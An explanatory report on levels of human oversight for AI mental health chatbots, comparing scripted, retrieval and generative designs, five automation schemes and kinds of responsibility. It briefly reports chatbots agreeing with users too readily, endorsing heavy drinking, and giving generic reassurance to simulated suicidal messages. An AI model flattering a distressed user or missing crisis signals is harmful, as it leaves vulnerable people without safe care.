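# Levels of human oversight in AI mental health chatbots and who is responsible for safety

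## How a mental health chatbot produces a reply and where a person can check it

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that talks with people about their mood, worries or symptoms to support or treat them. The first was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a therapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. Later programs delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour). For decades, people wrote nearly every line these programs sent. Large language models instead compose new text piece by piece, following patterns in an enormous body of writing, and nobody can list their possible replies beforehand.

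In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 mental health chatbots built on generative models. They cite a US survey in which up to one in five adolescents and young adults had turned to generative tools for mental health advice. They also describe a shortage of care that leaves up to 85% of people untreated, especially in poorer countries.

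Where a mental health chatbot's words come from is a separate question from whether a person reads them, though arguments about safety often merge the two. For example, a counsellor can read every line a language model drafts before it goes out, and a scripted app can run for years without anyone looking at its conversations. A developer (the company that builds the product) that advertises "clinical involvement" may mean that clinicians wrote every sentence, that they only picked examples for training a model, or that somebody read a batch of transcripts last month.

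### Where the words come from

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree. The program shows a question, the user taps a button or types a few words, and a rule matches the answer to a branch. The program then sends the sentence that a writer stored there. *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* (Kotov, Carcone and Towner, 2024) describes Bonobot, a stress-management chatbot in which keywords in the user's message trigger prepared scripts and templates. Woebot, for years the best-known therapy app, accepted a limited range of answers and replied with phrases from its writers.

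Scripted chatbots can contain machine learning. Woebot's scripted version ran all free text through a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to catch worrying statements. Writers still supplied the words, so the label "AI" on a product reveals very little about who wrote the reply. Sorting is the design's weak point. According to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, rule-based systems often misread ambiguous or complex messages and fall back on generic comforting phrases.

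Approved-content retrieval uses a library of answers that people have written and checked, instead of a tree. When a message arrives, the system reduces it to keywords, or to a string of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that with every stored answer, and sends the closest match unchanged. Developers can set a threshold so that a poor match produces a prewritten reply saying the system did not understand. A person has read every sentence the user can receive, but nobody has checked that the chosen answer suits that user, because the software selects it when the message arrives.

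*Reasoning Over Recall* (2026) defines retrieval-augmented generation as the pairing of a generative model with a searchable knowledge base. The system searches the knowledge base for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's message, and the model uses them to write a new reply. People often confuse this with retrieving an approved reply, but no one has approved what the model writes, even if the knowledge base contains no errors.

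A model can leave out a safety instruction when it rewords a stored passage. For example, suppose the store holds this passage: "Do not stop an antidepressant without talking to your prescriber. Some people feel well at first and have withdrawal symptoms later." A model could turn this into "It's common to feel well at first after stopping an antidepressant." The passage broadly supports that sentence, but the instruction to talk to a prescriber is missing. The search can also fetch the wrong passage, or the model can add something from its training that isn't in the store.

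Among the systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, the chatbot Ana retrieves material from a library curated by experts and uses a language model to expand or rephrase it. TeaBot, which helps users question their own negative thoughts, can decline to answer when its confidence is low. This prevents some bad replies, but the replies it does give are still not approved text.

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" can mislead a buyer because it covers systems that produce replies differently. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a chatbot for stroke survivors under European law, describes the technique as fetching an answer from pre-approved documents, with a language model "optionally" summarising or paraphrasing it. If the model does so, the user reads new text; otherwise, the system is doing approved-content retrieval. A clinic choosing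 a product therefore needs to know whether a model rewrites the retrieved passage.

A generative chatbot may have no library of prewritten replies. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the newest message into one long text, and the language model produces a reply by continuing that text. Developers influence the reply indirectly. Of the 21 systems in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, twelve used fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, and nine relied on carefully worded instructions.

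Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows how much a chatbot's replies depend on its training examples. According to *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, the team first trained Therabot on posts from online peer support groups, and it answered a user's low mood with expressions of despair. A version trained on transcripts of psychotherapy teaching films usually traced the user's problems to a parent by the fifth query. The team then spent three years, with more than 100 people, writing scenarios and good responses from scratch. This work shaped what Therabot was likely to write but did not involve approving each reply it later produced.

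*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared scripted and generative text in the same product. The team, from the company behind Woebot, gave 160 adults either the scripted version or one with generative elements for two weeks in late 2023. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted one. But the generative version also told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", a line that a scriptwriter would probably have cut. The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the example is better evidence of the kind of error than of how often it happens today.

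Many current products mix these methods. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, call a system hybrid when it combines scripted therapy modules with generative or other language-processing parts. The market has moved toward hybrids. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that the Woebot app closed in 2025 and that Wysa, once rule-based, now runs generative AI inside a fixed framework. With a hybrid, it helps to know which messages each part handles. One chatbot for students in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues used ChatGPT for ordinary supportive talk, but when it detected suicidality, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent prepared text that pointed to crisis lines.

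### Where a person can check

A person can first check a reply before it is sent. The software drafts the reply, and a person approves, edits or blocks it before the user sees anything. Real-time supervision comes close to this. For example, trained counsellors watched the replies of VCounselor, one of the systems in the review, throughout each session. Only review before sending lets a person keep a bad sentence from the user altogether, but the user has to wait until a reviewer is free.

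In after-the-fact monitoring, the chatbot sends its replies immediately and staff read some or all of them later. Staff can then contact the user, correct a mistake or raise an alarm, but the user has already read the reply and may have acted on it.

Published accounts of Therabot's clinical trial disagree about which of these two arrangements it used. According to the New York Times, a human reviewed every message before it was sent. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary of the trial paper on a British research blog, says trained staff supervised the replies "post-transmission" and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as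 expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. These corrections support the blog's account, because staff would not need to correct a reply with a participant who never received it. Therabot is therefore best understood as a case of monitoring after sending, which was demanding because about 100 participants sent an average of 260 messages each.

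Automatic flagging means staff don't have to read every conversation. A classifier scans each message for signs of danger, and a person or crisis service takes over the conversations it flags. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call. The developers had deliberately made the classifier oversensitive and the participants were not acutely ill, so the workload with sicker users is hard to predict from this result. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could follow conversations as they happened, and the chatbot flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for a human to follow up.

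However, a flag does not always alert a person. In the Woebot trial, it kept the message from the language model and gave the user a list of helplines, and the user had to decide whether to call. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of them employees of the health company Sword Health, tested a design in which the whole response to danger is automatic. A classifier reads each message along with all the earlier ones. If it detects possible risk, a second model checks whether the user is exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or recalling something long past. If this check still indicates risk, the software adds instructions from a crisis protocol to the input of the chatbot's language model, which writes its reply based on them. Areias and colleagues call this reply an escalation, although no person has learned of the conversation.

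Periodic audits come later still. Staff read a sample of past conversations, or all of them, to find faults in the product. After the Woebot trial, two team members read all 2,207 generated replies. They found no breach of the rules they had set in advance, but they considered four replies undesirable, including the one about hangovers. An audit can improve the next version of a chatbot, but it usually comes too late to help the person whose conversation is being read.

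A chatbot is fully automatic when no person reads its replies before the user does and no one routinely reads them afterwards. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that this was usual. They name seven systems with some kind of human oversight, though in one of them this was little more than a research team keeping in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring during use. A chatbot that escalates only flagged conversations to a person is also fully automatic in the rest, which are the great majority.

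### One message through three systems

A user might write, "I stopped my medication last week and I feel fine. Nobody would notice if I were gone." The medication could be an antihistamine or lithium. The user may be well, or may be in a lull before a relapse. The last sentence could be an expression of loneliness, a dark joke or a sign of a wish to die, and the user mentions no plan. This example is invented, so the paths below are inferred from how the systems work, not taken from recorded cases.

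An approved-content retrieval system has to find one stored answer for a message with two subjects. "Medication" is a strong, specific cue, so the closest match may well be a sound paragraph advising people to speak to their prescriber before changing a dose. That advice is correct and approved, but it doesn't address the second sentence. "I feel fine" could produce a worse match. Both versions of Woebot in the 2023 trial invited users in a good mood to write down things they were grateful for, and a system with a similar rule might send this user to a gratitude exercise. If no stored answer matches well, the chatbot replies that it did not understand, which is discouraging to read after a disclosure like this one.

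A classifier in front of the library might catch the message first, depending on its training. The instructions for labelling Woebot's training data defined concerning language as clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to recent action. "Nobody would notice if I were gone" states no intent, so a classifier that learned this definition correctly could let it through.

When replies are reviewed before sending, a language model drafts a reply and a counsellor reads it before it goes to the user. The counsellor can see that the last sentence of the user's message is the important one, delete the draft and ask directly about suicidal thoughts. This is the strongest position of the three, but it can still fail. A tired counsellor may release a draft because it is warm, fluent and sensible about the medication. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without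 checking it enough. The screen may show only the latest exchange, when the meaning of "gone" depends on what the user wrote ten minutes earlier. The counsellor probably does not know which medicine it was, and may have no authority to advise on it. If the message arrives at three in the morning, the draft may wait until somebody starts work.

Skilled readers also disagree about such messages. Areias and colleagues asked five psychologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to mark the point at which simulated conversations became risky. The psychologists mostly chose the same message, and when they differed, their choices were about two messages apart on average. If a remark is as indirect as this one, one reviewer might step in and another might wait to see what the user writes next.

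A fully automatic generative chatbot replies within seconds. Unlike the retrieval system, it can address both sentences, ask which medicine the user has stopped and ask plainly about suicide. But language models also tend to agree with users, and this user's claim to feel well is easy to agree with. A reply that congratulates the user on feeling well and adds a kind word about being missed would seem friendly but overlook both dangers. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, failed in a similar way when testers sent it simulated suicidal messages. It gave generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

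Automatic safeguards reduce that risk. Areias and colleagues estimated how often two general-purpose models would respond to risk as psychologists preferred. Adding their safety layer raised the figure from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B. The conversations were simulated, the company was testing its own design, and the ranges around the estimates are wide. Even if the estimates are accurate, more than one response in ten still fell short or went too far. This message would also be hard for the layer's second model, which screens out exaggeration, because "nobody would notice if I were gone" can easily be mistaken for exaggeration. If the safeguards clear the message, the conversation continues without any member of staff knowing about it.

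### Products for mental health and products that people use for it

A user could just as easily send the same message to ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general-purpose assistant. The developer of a purpose-built chatbot designs and offers it for mental health, and can build in a restricted scope, a crisis procedure and staff oversight from the start. A general-purpose chatbot becomes a mental health tool when users treat it as one. It has a developer but often no deployer. A deployer is the clinic, employer, charity or health service that offers a chatbot to the user, and it might have staff to read an alert.

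Some products fall between these and are harder to classify. A teenager in distress may not see much difference between the ten bots compared in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*: two general-purpose systems instructed to act as a therapist, two companion bots playing the same role, two "therapists" on a role-playing service, and four products that their makers marketed as therapeutic support.

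Whether the law treats a chatbot as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose that the developer states for it. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory as part of an ice lolly, but a medical device if it is intended for pressing down the tongue during an examination. A disclaimer does not settle the question, because European regulators also assess what the chatbot does and may reconsider its status if its behaviour repeatedly conflicts with its stated purpose.

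A chatbot's apparent role often differs from its stated purpose. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots. None had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators, and 59% presented themselves as medical experts, with words such as "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name or description.

### Kinds of responsibility

When a chatbot mishandles a message, responsibility can mean several things. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame and who ought to make amends. It doesn't depend on a law, several people can share it, and each person's share depends heavily on what they knew and could control. A reviewer who must clear hundreds of drafts in a shift arguably bears less of it than the manager who set that pace.

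Professional responsibility belongs to licensed practitioners, such as psychologists and doctors. They owe patients the standard of care that their profession sets, and a licensing board can discipline them if they fall short. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* says that if society treated language models as therapy, a licensed clinician would prescribe the chatbot, check whether it was working and manage any harmful effects. A chatbot without such a clinician would resemble an over-the-counter medicine. With no clinician to hold to a professional standard, safety would depend on the rules for the product.

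Regulatory responsibility is owed to a public authority. For example, a developer whose product counts as a medical device must produce evidence of safety and keep technical records. A deployer may also have duties. The authority can act on a breach even if no user has been harmed.

For an injured user, legal liability means that someone has to pay compensation. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. A claim over a defective product requires showing that the product was unsafe in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. In many legal systems, the claimant in a product case doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. That could matter a good deal with a generative chatbot, because its developer may have taken every usual precaution and still be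 unable to predict what it will write. Jurisdictions differ on whether software counts as a product, and on who would have to pay if the user who stopped the medication came to harm.

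## The schemes proposed for classifying chatbots by automation

A regulator that wants stricter rules for riskier chatbots needs a way to identify them, and a clinic needs a way to compare two products that both advertise "human oversight". Since 2024, clinicians and researchers have proposed at least five schemes for grading how far software takes over a therapist's work. The schemes use many of the same terms, but three grade chatbots by the share of the work that software does, one by how capable the software is, and one by what people use it for. A product can therefore rank near the top of one scheme and near the bottom of another.

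### Grading the share of the work

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) divides the use of language models in psychotherapy into three stages and illustrates them with CBT for insomnia. In the assistive stage, the model does one small, concrete task, such as collecting the patient's sleep diary before an ordinary session. In the collaborative stage, it summarises the diary, explains the reasons for restricting time in bed and proposes a sleep schedule. The therapist reviews and adapts this before discussing it with the patient. In the fully autonomous stage, the model delivers the whole course of treatment over several sessions, and no therapist adjusts the content beforehand.

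Assessment and technique also change from stage to stage, along with oversight. Assessment moves from questionnaires that a therapist picks to symptom tracking that runs in the background. The techniques become more abstract, moving from activity planning to Socratic questioning, in which questions lead patients to test their own beliefs. In real products, these features don't always change together. An app that no clinician monitors, and whose language model only teaches relaxation, has the narrow scope of the assistive stage but the lack of supervision of the fully autonomous one.

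The collaborative stage also combines two arrangements that protect patients very differently. In one, the model drafts messages and the therapist edits them before sending. In the other, which Stade and colleagues call more advanced, the chatbot talks to the patient without prior review of its messages, while a provider monitors the conversation and takes over when necessary.

Each stage has drawbacks. Supervising an assistive tool takes up the therapist's time. Collaborative drafts may need so much correction that they save little work, and busy therapists may fail to check them, especially if they have to take on more patients because AI is helping. A fully autonomous system might miss a suicide risk or give harmful care. Stade and colleagues suggest that assistive and collaborative uses are more appropriate in the short and medium term, and leave open whether full automation should be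 a goal.

Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan (2024), in *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare*, consider psychiatric care beyond therapy. They write about agents, which are language-model systems that break a given goal into smaller tasks and work through them in a loop, checking their progress as they go. Such an agent could take on triage (sorting patients by urgency), diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and documentation. They distinguish only two levels of autonomy and set no threshold between them. A low-level agent may handle a narrow range of tasks and need a person's approval for most actions, while a high-level agent may handle a broad range and need approval for far fewer.

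Grabb and colleagues classify software that writes up appointment notes as low-level automation. Their high-level example is an agent that treats a patient with mild depression. It provides CBT, prescribes the antidepressant fluoxetine, adjusts the dose, and tracks symptoms through questionnaires and biometric data. A psychiatrist supervises remotely and intervenes only in a crisis or if the patient gets worse. Grabb and colleagues offer this example as something concrete to debate and say they don't endorse it.

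They also argue that a model must be able to recognise and handle a psychiatric emergency before anyone uses it in this way. To test this, they wrote 16 short questionnaires, with guidance from psychiatrists, in which a simulated user showed signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania or depression. They ran each questionnaire five times on ten general-purpose models, and psychiatrists labelled the replies. Only Claude 3 Opus had no questionnaire rated unsafe, with twelve rated safe and four borderline. Mistral-instruct-7b did worst, with twelve rated unsafe. The replies date from March 2024, so the scores are poor evidence about current products. The test is still useful because it assesses a model's fitness for the work separately from how much the model is allowed to do without human approval.

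Zac Imel, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Utah, and five colleagues ask which part of psychotherapy the software automates. Their paper, *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (2025), went online in November 2025 and appeared in print in April 2026. A news article, the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, describes its four categories:

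- Category A: chatbots follow decision trees and send content that people wrote in advance.
- Category B: AI reviews therapists' sessions and gives feedback or ratings.
- Category C: AI suggests interventions or wording to a human therapist, who delivers the care.
- Category D: an agent generates its own replies and deals with the patient directly, "possibly with supervision".

In Categories B and C, the patient talks with a human therapist, so a chatbot that talks to patients itself must go in A or D. Category D includes every generative one, from those whose conversations a counsellor watches live to those that nobody has checked since launch.

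Published accounts differ on what Category D covers. *The Therabot Is In*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, states that supervision in Category D varies but "there is still human oversight". Read strictly, that description would leave an unsupervised agent without a category. The abstract of *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* places humans who supervise AI under "collaborative systems" and lists agents that generate interventions separately. The letter D alone does not show whether an agent is supervised, though the column adds that each category has sublevels, which may make that distinction.

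Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist and co-author, asks in the University of Utah article why anyone would deploy the riskiest version of a tool when lighter ones, such as note-taking software, can already help clinicians. Imel favours using language models to evaluate and train therapists. He also co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI-based quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services, so he has a commercial interest close to Category B. That interest is relevant to his recommendation, but it is no reason to reject the categories.

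### Grading ability or use

In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) propose five stages based on what a system can technically do. Two of their main criteria are how long the system can stay coherent and how detailed a picture of the patient it can maintain.

A stage 1 system can answer written exam-style questions. A stage 2 system can carry out an individual technique, such as Socratic questioning, through one coherent conversation. A stage 3 system connects its work across several weeks and forms a basic picture of the case, but it stops fairly often when it meets ambiguity or risk. A stage 4 system can conduct most of a standard treatment over months and call for a person when it is unsure. A stage 5 system, which is hypothetical with current technology, could provide complete therapy for almost all patients, including rare and extreme cases.

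These stages treat supervision only as something a system's weaknesses make necessary. A therapist has to structure the treatment at stage 2, oversee it continuously at stage 3 and step in occasionally at stage 4. Whether a therapist does so depends on the company or clinic. A company could put a stage 2 chatbot in an app store with no clinician supervising it, where it would act more independently than a stage 4 system in a well-staffed clinic. Schuster and colleagues recognise this, writing that developers can build computationally simple systems with high "patient-facing autonomy" and that these may still do patients some good. A higher stage therefore means a more capable system, which may or may not have more freedom to act.

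They also distinguish what a system can do from how much it helps patients. Even a stage 5 system might help less than a human therapist, perhaps because it has no lived experience. Based on research on internet-delivered CBT, they expect therapist-guided treatment to remain more effective for the foreseeable future.

Placing a real product in one of these stages is difficult at present because most mental health benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) still use fixed questions or short exchanges, while the higher stages depend on performance over weeks or months. Outside mental health, too, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests. A benchmark can show that a model is able to do a task alone, but whether it does so in a particular clinic depends on whether staff are assigned to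 supervise it.

The scheme in Brenner, in *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, starts from what people use a system for. Brenner, a mental health clinician, adapted it from the AI company Anthropic, whose safety levels rank AI systems by how much they could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as the building of biological weapons. His AI safety levels for mental health (ASL-MH) run from 1 to 6:

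- ASL-MH 1: general-purpose AI with no mental health function. Basic ethics guidelines apply.
- ASL-MH 2: apps that provide educational information. They need medical disclaimers and expert review, and may not give personal advice.
- ASL-MH 3: apps that offer supportive conversation, mood tracking and connections to crisis services. They need human oversight, and Brenner would ban them from settings that treat acutely ill patients.
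- ASL-MH 4: systems that support clinical decisions or carry out structured assessments. Only licensed professionals may use them.
- ASL-MH 5: autonomous agents that give personalised therapeutic guidance. They require "co-managed care", mandatory human oversight and limits on their autonomy.
- ASL-MH 6: advanced experimental systems with unknown capabilities. They stay in research settings, under international oversight.

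Of the five schemes, only Brenner's generally ties a product's level to a specified duty of oversight. However, he does not define oversight, so a company could claim to provide it by reading every reply or by auditing a few transcripts each quarter. ASL-MH 1 is also hard to apply to general-purpose assistants that people use for support anyway. In a survey Brenner cites, which was still awaiting peer review, 48.7% of 499 US respondents had used language models for psychological support in the previous year. He calls his levels preliminary and wants a panel of experts to take the work further.

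### The comparison with self-driving cars

Much of the language of levels comes from the car industry. The Society of Automotive Engineers publishes a standard, J3016, that grades driving automation. According to Schuster and colleagues' summary, at level 3 the car does all the driving under specific conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the driver can become a passive passenger.

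According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the standard in 2025 for AI agents in general. At their top level, the system performs every task without oversight or control. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) defines three levels of medical agent, drawing partly on self-driving cars. At the highest level, the agent completes a whole clinical process with little oversight, but exceptional cases still go to a person. Whether a "fully autonomous" system has human backup therefore depends on the scheme.

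Stade and colleagues compare the assistive stage to automatic emergency braking, the collaborative stage to adaptive cruise control and the fully autonomous stage to a driverless car. Srikumar also uses the analogy to explain that an AI therapist is at the extreme end of a range, and that other points on the range may carry different risks. The comparison suits a general audience because most people know that a car can be partly automated and that the driver may still have to pay attention.

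Schuster and colleagues accept the comparison as a rough guide to how the technology may progress, but they raise several objections, one of which is technical. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car's sensors may produce a terabyte of data an hour, whereas an hour of speech produces far less than a gigabyte. Conversation is still difficult because so much of its meaning is hidden, as when the user in the earlier example wrote that nobody would notice if they were gone. This objection concerns how quickly the technology might improve and has little bearing on who should check it.

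Their more fundamental objection is that therapy requires patients to take an active part, for example by examining their own thoughts or facing something they fear. A passenger, by contrast, can sleep through a journey in a driverless car and still arrive. Schuster and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car should relieve its user of effort, while a good therapeutic system should engage its user as effectively as possible. They suggest the term "agentic guidance capability" for this ability to engage users.

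Schuster and colleagues also point out that the car standard gives odd results when applied literally to therapy. Waymo's driverless taxis operate at level 4, and a remote operator can intervene when a car meets an ambiguous situation. By the same logic, internet-based therapy in which a therapist helps only on request could already count as level 4, although most such programmes are rather static. They cite a meta-analysis that found no clinically relevant difference between guidance on request and regular guidance. It did find differences in patients' motivation, a factor that would hardly matter for taxi passengers.

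The comparison with cars has a further weakness for safety, because with a mental health chatbot the person at risk and the person who must take over are different people. The driver of a partly automated car has to take over when needed, watches the road and could be hurt in a crash. A chatbot's user may be too distressed to notice a bad reply, and the clinician who is supposed to take over is somewhere else, perhaps responsible for dozens of conversations at once. A useful level for chatbots would therefore have to define the job of somebody outside the conversation, as a car's level does for the driver, including how soon that person can act.

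Schuster and colleagues criticise Stade's three stages for relying more on the analogy with self-driving cars than on psychiatric testing, but they describe the two schemes as broadly convergent. Both schemes end with a system that can work alone.

### Three products in five schemes

Three hypothetical products illustrate the differences. The first is a scripted therapy app whose conversations nobody reads. The second drafts replies for a counsellor, who approves each one before it is sent. The third is a generative chatbot that replies immediately, and a clinician reads its transcripts the next day. The placements below are inferences from the published definitions.

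| Scheme | Scripted therapy app | Tool that drafts replies for a counsellor | Generative chatbot with next-day reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stade and colleagues | Outside the scheme, which covers language models | Collaborative | Fully autonomous if it delivers a full course of therapy; otherwise no clear stage |
| Grabb and colleagues | Outside the scheme, which covers language-model agents | Low-level | High-level in needing no approval, low-level in scope if it only provides treatment |
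| Imel and colleagues | Category A | Category C | Category D |
| Schuster and colleagues | Closest to stage 1 | Stage 2 or 3, depending on the model | Stage 2 or 3, depending on the model |
| Brenner | ASL-MH 2 if it only informs, 3 if it offers support | Closest to ASL-MH 4 | ASL-MH 3 if it offers support, 5 if it gives personalised therapeutic guidance |

Only Imel's scheme gives each product its own clear category. Schuster's scheme can put the drafting tool and the generative chatbot in the same stage because both may run on the same language model, even though only the drafting tool lets a person stop a careless reply before the user sees it.

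If the clinic stops reading the chatbot's transcripts, the chatbot's place in Stade's scheme stays the same because the clinician never had direct oversight of the conversation. Its place in Grabb's scheme also stays the same because nobody was approving replies. The chatbot remains in Category D if that category includes unsupervised agents, as the University of Utah article implies. Its stage in Schuster's scheme doesn't change because the model is no less capable than before. The only clear change is under Brenner's levels, where the clinic no longer meets the requirement for human oversight. The other four schemes are therefore little help in this case to a buyer who wants to know whether anyone is monitoring the chatbot.

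The main levels also don't distinguish between fast and slow monitoring. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Review that fast might allow a correction to reach the user during the conversation, which next-day review would not.

The term "human in the loop" is equally unreliable because its meaning varies between sources. Stade and colleagues use it for the collaborative stage, in which a therapist either edits drafts or monitors a chatbot. Schuster and colleagues use it for stage 4, where therapists intervene only occasionally. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, it means that a clinician reviews the software's output before any clinical action. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic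 AI* applies it to systems in which clinicians review transcripts. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) contrasts it with "human-on-the-loop" oversight and urges clinicians, developers and regulators to ask how a human is involved. A buyer can ask when the person reads the chatbot's reply and whether they can stop it.

None of the five schemes gives approved-content retrieval its own main level. Imel's comes closest with Category A, which, according to APS, includes systems in which patients write freely and an algorithm selects the best reply from those that people have written in advance. But Category A also includes decision trees with buttons, which don't have retrieval's risk of choosing a sound answer to the wrong question. Retrieval may have a sublevel within Category A.

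The other schemes accommodate it less well. Stade's and Grabb's cover systems built on language models, and Schuster's stage 1 groups predefined responses with simple dynamic ones. Brenner's ASL-MH 2 requires expert review, but it covers any app that only provides information, regardless of how the app produces its text. *More than a chatbot* separates the two designs in its history of therapy chatbots but does not make them levels. Early rule-based systems had users pick from set options, and later pattern-matching systems accepted freer input but still gave only predefined responses.

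The gap matters because a small change in software can move a retrieval product from one end of Imel's scheme to the other. A product that sends stored answers unchanged belongs in Category A, but it fits Category D better once a language model starts to rephrase them, even if the library, the screen and the marketing stay the same. Hybrids raise a similar problem. The student chatbot described earlier used ChatGPT for ordinary talk and prepared text when it detected suicidality, so it would belong in D for most of a conversation and in A when the danger was greatest.

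### What the levels say about responsibility

None of the five schemes assigns responsibility for harm to a particular party in its main levels. Stade and colleagues say the field would have to work out who is responsible in a case of malpractice involving a fully autonomous system, but they don't answer the question. Grabb and colleagues hold developers responsible for refining their models to meet safety guidelines, but this duty to prevent harm doesn't settle who should answer for harm that happens anyway.

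They also explain that shared responsibility is hard to divide because users, deployers and developers may want different things from a chatbot, and it is unclear whose wishes should prevail. For instance, a health service might want the chatbot to refuse all talk of suicide, to reduce its legal risk, while a patient might need to talk about suicidal thoughts with something that responds kindly. If the chatbot refuses and the patient comes to harm, the deployer's choice has contributed to the outcome, even though the developer built the system and its level of autonomy never changed.

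In the University of Utah article, Srikumar says that the same questions about consent, mistakes and responsibility arise at every level of automation, but that their impact changes. This is plausible, because a therapist who uses a Category C tool still delivers the care and has a professional duty to the patient. In Category D, there may be no such therapist, and the developer or deployer is the more obvious party to hold responsible. Who must pay compensation depends on the law, which a later section covers.

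Schuster and colleagues write that responsibility becomes more pressing when a system combines agency with high capability. But they also say that a weak system can have a great deal of freedom, and this combination may be more urgent for patients today. They describe their stages as a taxonomy only and leave legal and regulatory rules to others. Brenner says government agencies are responsible for overseeing the unrestricted use of language models, but does not say how developers and clinicians should share the blame.

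Two related frameworks start from the clinician's role and define responsibility more clearly. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* sorts a therapist's work into relational, adaptive and accountability functions. Under accountability, the therapist remains responsible for judgment, risk and how different parts of care fit together, even when AI assists. This makes responsibility clear when a therapist is involved, but not when someone downloads a chatbot and uses it alone.

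Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*, distinguish between partial and full replacement of human practitioners. In blended care, one form of partial replacement, the patient and a professional decide together how to divide treatment between face-to-face sessions and software. Herbener and colleagues argue that even partial replacement affects the professional obligations that protect patients and could undermine patients' rights and safety. Their argument is theoretical, but the distinction is useful in practice because it describes the patient's care as a whole. The same chatbot can be a partial replacement in one clinic and a full replacement in another, and the number of professionals with duties to the patient may differ between the two.

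### The call for a common taxonomy

On 6 November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. They agreed that a common taxonomy of a device's level of impact and autonomy would be "an important initial step" in reducing the risks, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). An outside speaker had presented the automation levels for self-driving vehicles as an example from another industry.

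The summary records advice and did not create a taxonomy. Researchers were still proposing separate schemes in 2026. In July, Schuster and colleagues published their five stages, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* proposed three levels for medical agents. In September, *Defining AI Agents* set out more than one scale of autonomy for AI agents in general. These papers suggest that researchers had not agreed on a common scheme, but they do not show whether the FDA has since adopted one.

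The advisers named both impact and autonomy, and a common taxonomy should rate the two separately. An unsupervised app that suggests breathing exercises has high autonomy but, for most users, a fairly low potential for harm. A tool that drafts messages to suicidal callers has low autonomy because a counsellor approves every message, but a bad draft that the counsellor misses could lead to a death. On a single scale of autonomy, the breathing app would rank above the crisis tool and might face stricter rules.

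## The view that a licensed clinician must approve what the patient receives

The strictest of the four main views on oversight of mental health chatbots is that a licensed clinician must approve anything therapeutic before the patient receives it. Software may write up notes or draft a treatment plan, but a psychologist, counsellor or social worker decides what the patient gets. US professional associations have argued for versions of this view, and since 2025 several states have put parts of it into law.

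### Training, duty and a licence to lose

Clinicians learn to judge patients over years of study and practice. In an answer published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron describes this judgment as sensitivity to a patient's tone of voice, emotional state and shifts in body language. He tells his patients that he is better at it than he was five years ago and expects to be better still in ten years.

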